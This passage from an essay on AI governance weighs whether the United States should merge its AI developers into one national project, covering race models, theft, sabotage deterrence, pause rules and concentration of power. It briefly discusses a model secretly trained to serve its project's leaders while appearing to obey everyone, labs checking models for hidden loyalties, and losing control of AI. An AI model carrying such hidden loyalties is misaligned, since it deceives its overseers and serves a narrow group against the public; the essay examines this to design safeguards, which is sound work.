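- **µ** is the importance of capability. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, so if µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win. But the cut also makes its own system more dangerous. That costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

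s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams raise the risk because each one is less likely to win. It therefore has less to lose from building an unsafe system, while it gains as much as before from cutting a corner.

Suppose four American companies and one Chinese company are competing, with µ at 1 and enmity at 0.4. Each chooses a safety level of 1 / (0.4 × 5) = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If the United States merges its four companies and enmity stays the same, both remaining teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears. But the merger might turn a commercial contest into one between two states. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5, and the risk is 50 per cent, the same as before the merger.

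Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows their results for the same example.

| Risk of disaster (µ = 1) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 0.4 | 50 per cent | 68 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Two teams, enmity 0.4 | 0 per cent | 52 per cent | 35 per cent |
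| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |

Nobody can measure enmity or µ for real developers, so the percentages are only illustrative. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.4 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 0.6 per cent with five teams and 2.6 per cent with two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

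The result also depends on the strong assumptions that the first team to finish wins outright, only its precautions matter, all teams are equally hostile to one another, and no regulator intervenes. If AI stays an ordinary technology, nobody wins outright and the argument mostly fails. A law that held every team to a safety level of at least 0.9 would also change the result, because the risk could not then exceed 10 per cent, however many teams there were.

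Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that such regulation is feasible. It adds that competition can improve safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Customers may also prefer safer products, but only if they can tell which ones are safer. They cannot see how carefully a developer isolates its tests, which is where OpenAI's precautions failed in July 2026.

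### When the rival is a foreign state

The United States can't set a safety level for a Chinese developer by law or absorb it through an American merger. Enmity is also likely to be higher between states than between companies. Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins would put him near the top of the enmity scale.

The best argument for a merger is that it could lengthen America's lead. In the version of the race where every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity. With enmity at 1, increasing the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the safety level from 0.3 to 0.6. A project that pooled all American compute might get further ahead and spend the extra time on precautions.

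China might respond to a takeover by centralising its own developers, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Merging AI developers into a single project might also make the work more bureaucratic and produce fewer new ideas. Extra government money might not help much, since *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) estimates that AI already receives the resources of a dozen Manhattan Projects. And a government that had justified its project by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to use its lead to slow down. Forethought thinks a merger would probably intensify the race, but accepts that it could be wrong if China lacks the compute to respond.

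The project's leaders would also need to know how large their lead was. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. She wants a separate body to assess China's progress, so that the people building AGI can't exaggerate it to justify going faster. Accurate intelligence would help if it showed a long lead, but could make both sides take more risks if it showed a close race.

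### One target for thieves and saboteurs

A single project would probably be easier to guard than several companies. Suppose each of four companies had a 20 per cent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft would be 59 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for one equally secure project. Real thefts would not be independent, because spies who could break into one company could probably break into the rest, so a single project would still be safer, but by less than in this invented example.

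Merging the American AI developers into one government project would give thieves more reason to attack it, since they could steal every developer's work at once. The Manhattan Project was secret and heavily guarded, yet Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked at Los Alamos, separately passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. If so, a merger would bring the spies into the project unless officials caught them during vetting.

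Forethought expects a merger to do more to stop criminals and smaller states from stealing model weights than to stop China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal them. It also sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies. If that is right, most of the security benefit doesn't require a merger.

China might also try to stop the project rather than copy it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would act to prevent a rival from building a system that could dominate it. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the AI company Scale AI at the time. They expect a threatened state to begin with covert sabotage, move to overt cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres as a last resort. They call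 this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They present it as a description of how states would behave and deny that they are calling for attacks.

On this view, an openly declared national project would be especially provocative because it would show that the United States was seeking dominance. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks calls an American "AI Manhattan Project" "ill-advised". He also told Lawfare, a website on law and national security, that neither country can count on a substantial lead.

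A government takeover would be harder to keep secret than the atomic bomb project was, because it would absorb some of the most valuable companies in the world. Even the bomb project's secrecy gave it away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin.

One answer to Hendrycks is that private developers would provoke sabotage too. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would threaten any AI project they saw as an imminent danger to their survival, which could include a company's. But a company that sells its model to foreign customers may look less threatening than a government that keeps its model to itself.

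Another answer is that sabotage would not work well. A reader commenting on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* objects that cyberattacks disable data centres for days or weeks at most, and that several companies own dozens of large sites. This objection applies better to the present arrangement than to a centralised project, which might depend on a few guarded sites. Physical attacks could do more lasting damage, but China would risk war with a nuclear power.

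The threat of sabotage might even be useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that mutual deterrence would slow both countries down, not speed them up. But deterrence works only while each side can see and disrupt the other's project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival state's spies. A project that reached SL5 would keep those spies out. China might then be able to stop it only with missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable.

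### More time to stop, less outside scrutiny

The head of a centralised project could stop work without losing customers to an American competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse considers this an important advantage, because the project could set one standard for when to pause. Private companies find it harder to keep to such standards. In 2025, for example, Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

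She proposes that any member of the technical staff should be able to halt a training run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. A longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, and eventually from a board. The president could also order a halt.

Her plan would also require approval at four points: before the main training run, after it, before staff begin using the model for research, and before the model gets access to new systems or data. Each time, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe, so that the people who wanted to continue would not judge the danger themselves.

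These rules might stop the project. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. But the government could waive the rules under pressure to beat China. The project would have more authority to stop than a private company, but it might not be any more willing to do so.

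A government-run project would face less outside scrutiny. Much of what the public knows about frontier models comes from independent testers and the companies' own reports, and a classified project could end both. In the 1950s, the Atomic Energy Commission assured people living near its Nevada test site that fallout was not a danger to them. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1990, Congress apologised and offered compensation to those who had fallen ill from the fallout.

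If a government takeover made the project secret, inspectors with security clearances could still examine it, but outside scientists could not repeat the inspectors' tests, and journalists could not easily report that officials had ignored the results. Private developers already withhold a great deal as well.

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. They compare an American national project with lightly regulated private development, and rate the risk of losing control of AI as high under both. In their ratings, a national project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low, but raises the risks of war and permanent authoritarian rule from medium to high. These ratings are judgements, and stricter regulation might improve the private option. Barnett and Scher reject both options and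 want an international agreement to halt frontier development.

### Innovation and civilian use

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Adam Thierer argues that government ownership would hold back innovation. Nobody knows in advance which methods and products will succeed, so companies have to find out by competing. If the government owned them, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He also warns that government control of a communications technology endangers free speech.

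The US Post Office took over the country's telephone companies in August 1918, raised long-distance rates, introduced a charge for new connections, and returned the companies a year later. That was too short a period to show how public control affects innovation.

Governments have also developed major new technologies when they had a clear goal and plenty of money, as with the atomic bomb and the Moon landings. They have been worse at finding out what millions of customers want, which matters more for most uses of AI. Thierer's case is therefore strong against a centralised project that controls both research and products.

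Thierer's argument is weaker against small equity stakes, which he treats as a form of nationalisation. The government holds 9.9 per cent of Intel's shares but doesn't choose its chip designs. The broad taxes and general regulations he prefers would also do less than a takeover to stop a company from releasing a single dangerous model.

Forethought describes a compromise in which a centralised project would limit itself to training and testing the largest models, and would give several private companies access to slightly less advanced ones to adapt and sell. GPS has worked somewhat like this. The government owns the satellites, while private companies build the receivers and most of the services that depend on them. But until May 2000 the Pentagon deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. When it stopped, civilian receivers could locate themselves up to ten times more precisely.

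Civilian users of a centralised AI project might also have to wait for useful models, because a monopoly has much less reason to release them than a private developer that could lose customers to competitors. If models matched top biologists and programmers, a government could argue that the security benefit justified the delay. If AI stayed an ordinary technology, hospitals and manufacturers would face much the same delay for very little security benefit.

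### Who would hold the power

A coup usually needs the cooperation of many people, and it can fail if soldiers won't fire or officials won't carry out orders. If AI systems did much of the work of soldiers and officials, whoever controlled those systems would need far fewer people to cooperate. Forethought considers this danger greater with a single project, because no other Western developer would have comparable systems. The project's leaders might also secretly train a model to serve them while it appeared to obey everyone. With no competitors, fewer independent experts could discover the deception.

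A centralised project would also work more closely with the president than several companies would. The government already controls the armed forces, the police and the intelligence agencies, and would then control the best AI too. Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" for this reason, but stresses its uncertainty. Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from AI that people can't control below 10 per cent, and say a higher estimate might change their conclusion.

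National security journalist Spencer Ackerman thinks private owners are the greater danger. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that the executives who control AI are untrustworthy and that the public can't see what happens inside their companies. He points out that some AI researchers keep building systems they think might kill everyone. He wants the government to use the DPA to take the companies without paying for them, which neither the act nor the Constitution allows.

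Ackerman also attacks a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He unfairly describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people, but a threshold for blocking a model doesn't legalise harm below it. His complaint about secrecy is much stronger, but the government could put inspectors inside the companies without owning them.

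Ackerman's proposal also conflicts with his worry that AI companies are becoming part of what he calls the "Security State". A takeover would give their models directly to the president and the security agencies. He could reply that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. That is an advantage of public control, but it would matter little if a president could use the models to stay in power.

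Aguirre warns that a handful of giant AI companies might take over governments or be taken over by them. On this account, the danger is concentrated power, and a merger would concentrate it further. Courts, competitors and a much stronger government now limit what an AI company can do. A centralised project would have no domestic competitors, and the government would have less reason to restrain it.

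The comparison would be closer if one company got so far ahead that it had no real competitors either. Regulators could try to prevent that. Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to offer other companies cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell them the weights of models trained with about a tenth as much effective compute.

### Safeguards for a state-run project

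Several safeguards could make a centralised project less dangerous, and each meets a different objection.

| Safeguard | Objection it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight by Congress and a board with legal powers | Secrecy; pressure to ignore risks | Overseers may lack independence or be unable to speak publicly |
| Several contractors | Lost innovation; too few independent experts | Contractors may race one another, and there are more places to guard |
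| Limits on domestic use | Coups, surveillance and political manipulation | The government has to enforce the limits on itself |
| A date for return to private hands | Permanent state control | Congress can extend it, and the government may refuse to release dangerous models |
| Shared control with allies | Abuse by one government | Slower decisions, and more people with access |

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that Congress model the project's board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board she proposes would judge only technical safety, since a board that also decided how to use AI against other countries would become a new concentration of power. But a president might dismiss members who disagreed with him. In June 2025, Trump dismissed a member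 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which she also cites as a precedent.

Congress has sometimes failed to stop abuses it knew about. Its intelligence committees knew for years that the National Security Agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls, but the public learned of it only from a leak in 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. A government AI project would need public reporting wherever possible, and legal protection for staff who took their concerns to Congress.

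A nationalised AI project could use several contractors, with two or more laboratories checking each other's models for hidden loyalties and other dangerous behaviour. The US nuclear weapons programme has a similar arrangement. In 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore to compete with Los Alamos, and scientists at each still review the other's designs. The AI laboratories might also race each other, but they would answer to an authority that could make them all stop.

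Forethought suggests limiting the project's political influence by restricting its rights to make money, advertise, invest in media companies or lobby. Congress could also forbid the project to help with policing or elections, much as it has denied the CIA police powers since 1947. To detect violations, independent inspectors would need records of how officials used the models.

Neither Forethought nor Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a date for returning the project to private hands. Congress set time limits for returning the railways and the wartime factories, but an AI developer would be harder to return. Many of its customers and researchers might have left, and the government would be very unlikely to hand over a model it regarded as a weapon. The government could instead sell the commercial business and keep only the dangerous models. Congress could also make the project's authority expire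 unless renewed, though it might keep renewing it, as it has with the Defense Production Act.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that several democracies share control in a partnership led by the United States. A president who wanted to misuse the models would then need to persuade or deceive other governments. This check would be stronger if the allies held some of the compute and could refuse to run a model than if everything stayed on American soil.

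Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances. Rules alone might not be enough, because the government that made them could suspend them in an emergency. Safeguards are harder to remove when others hold some of the power, such as a second laboratory with its own experts, companies with their own copies of slightly older models, or allies with their own data centres. But each extra copy or site is also another place where a model could be stolen.
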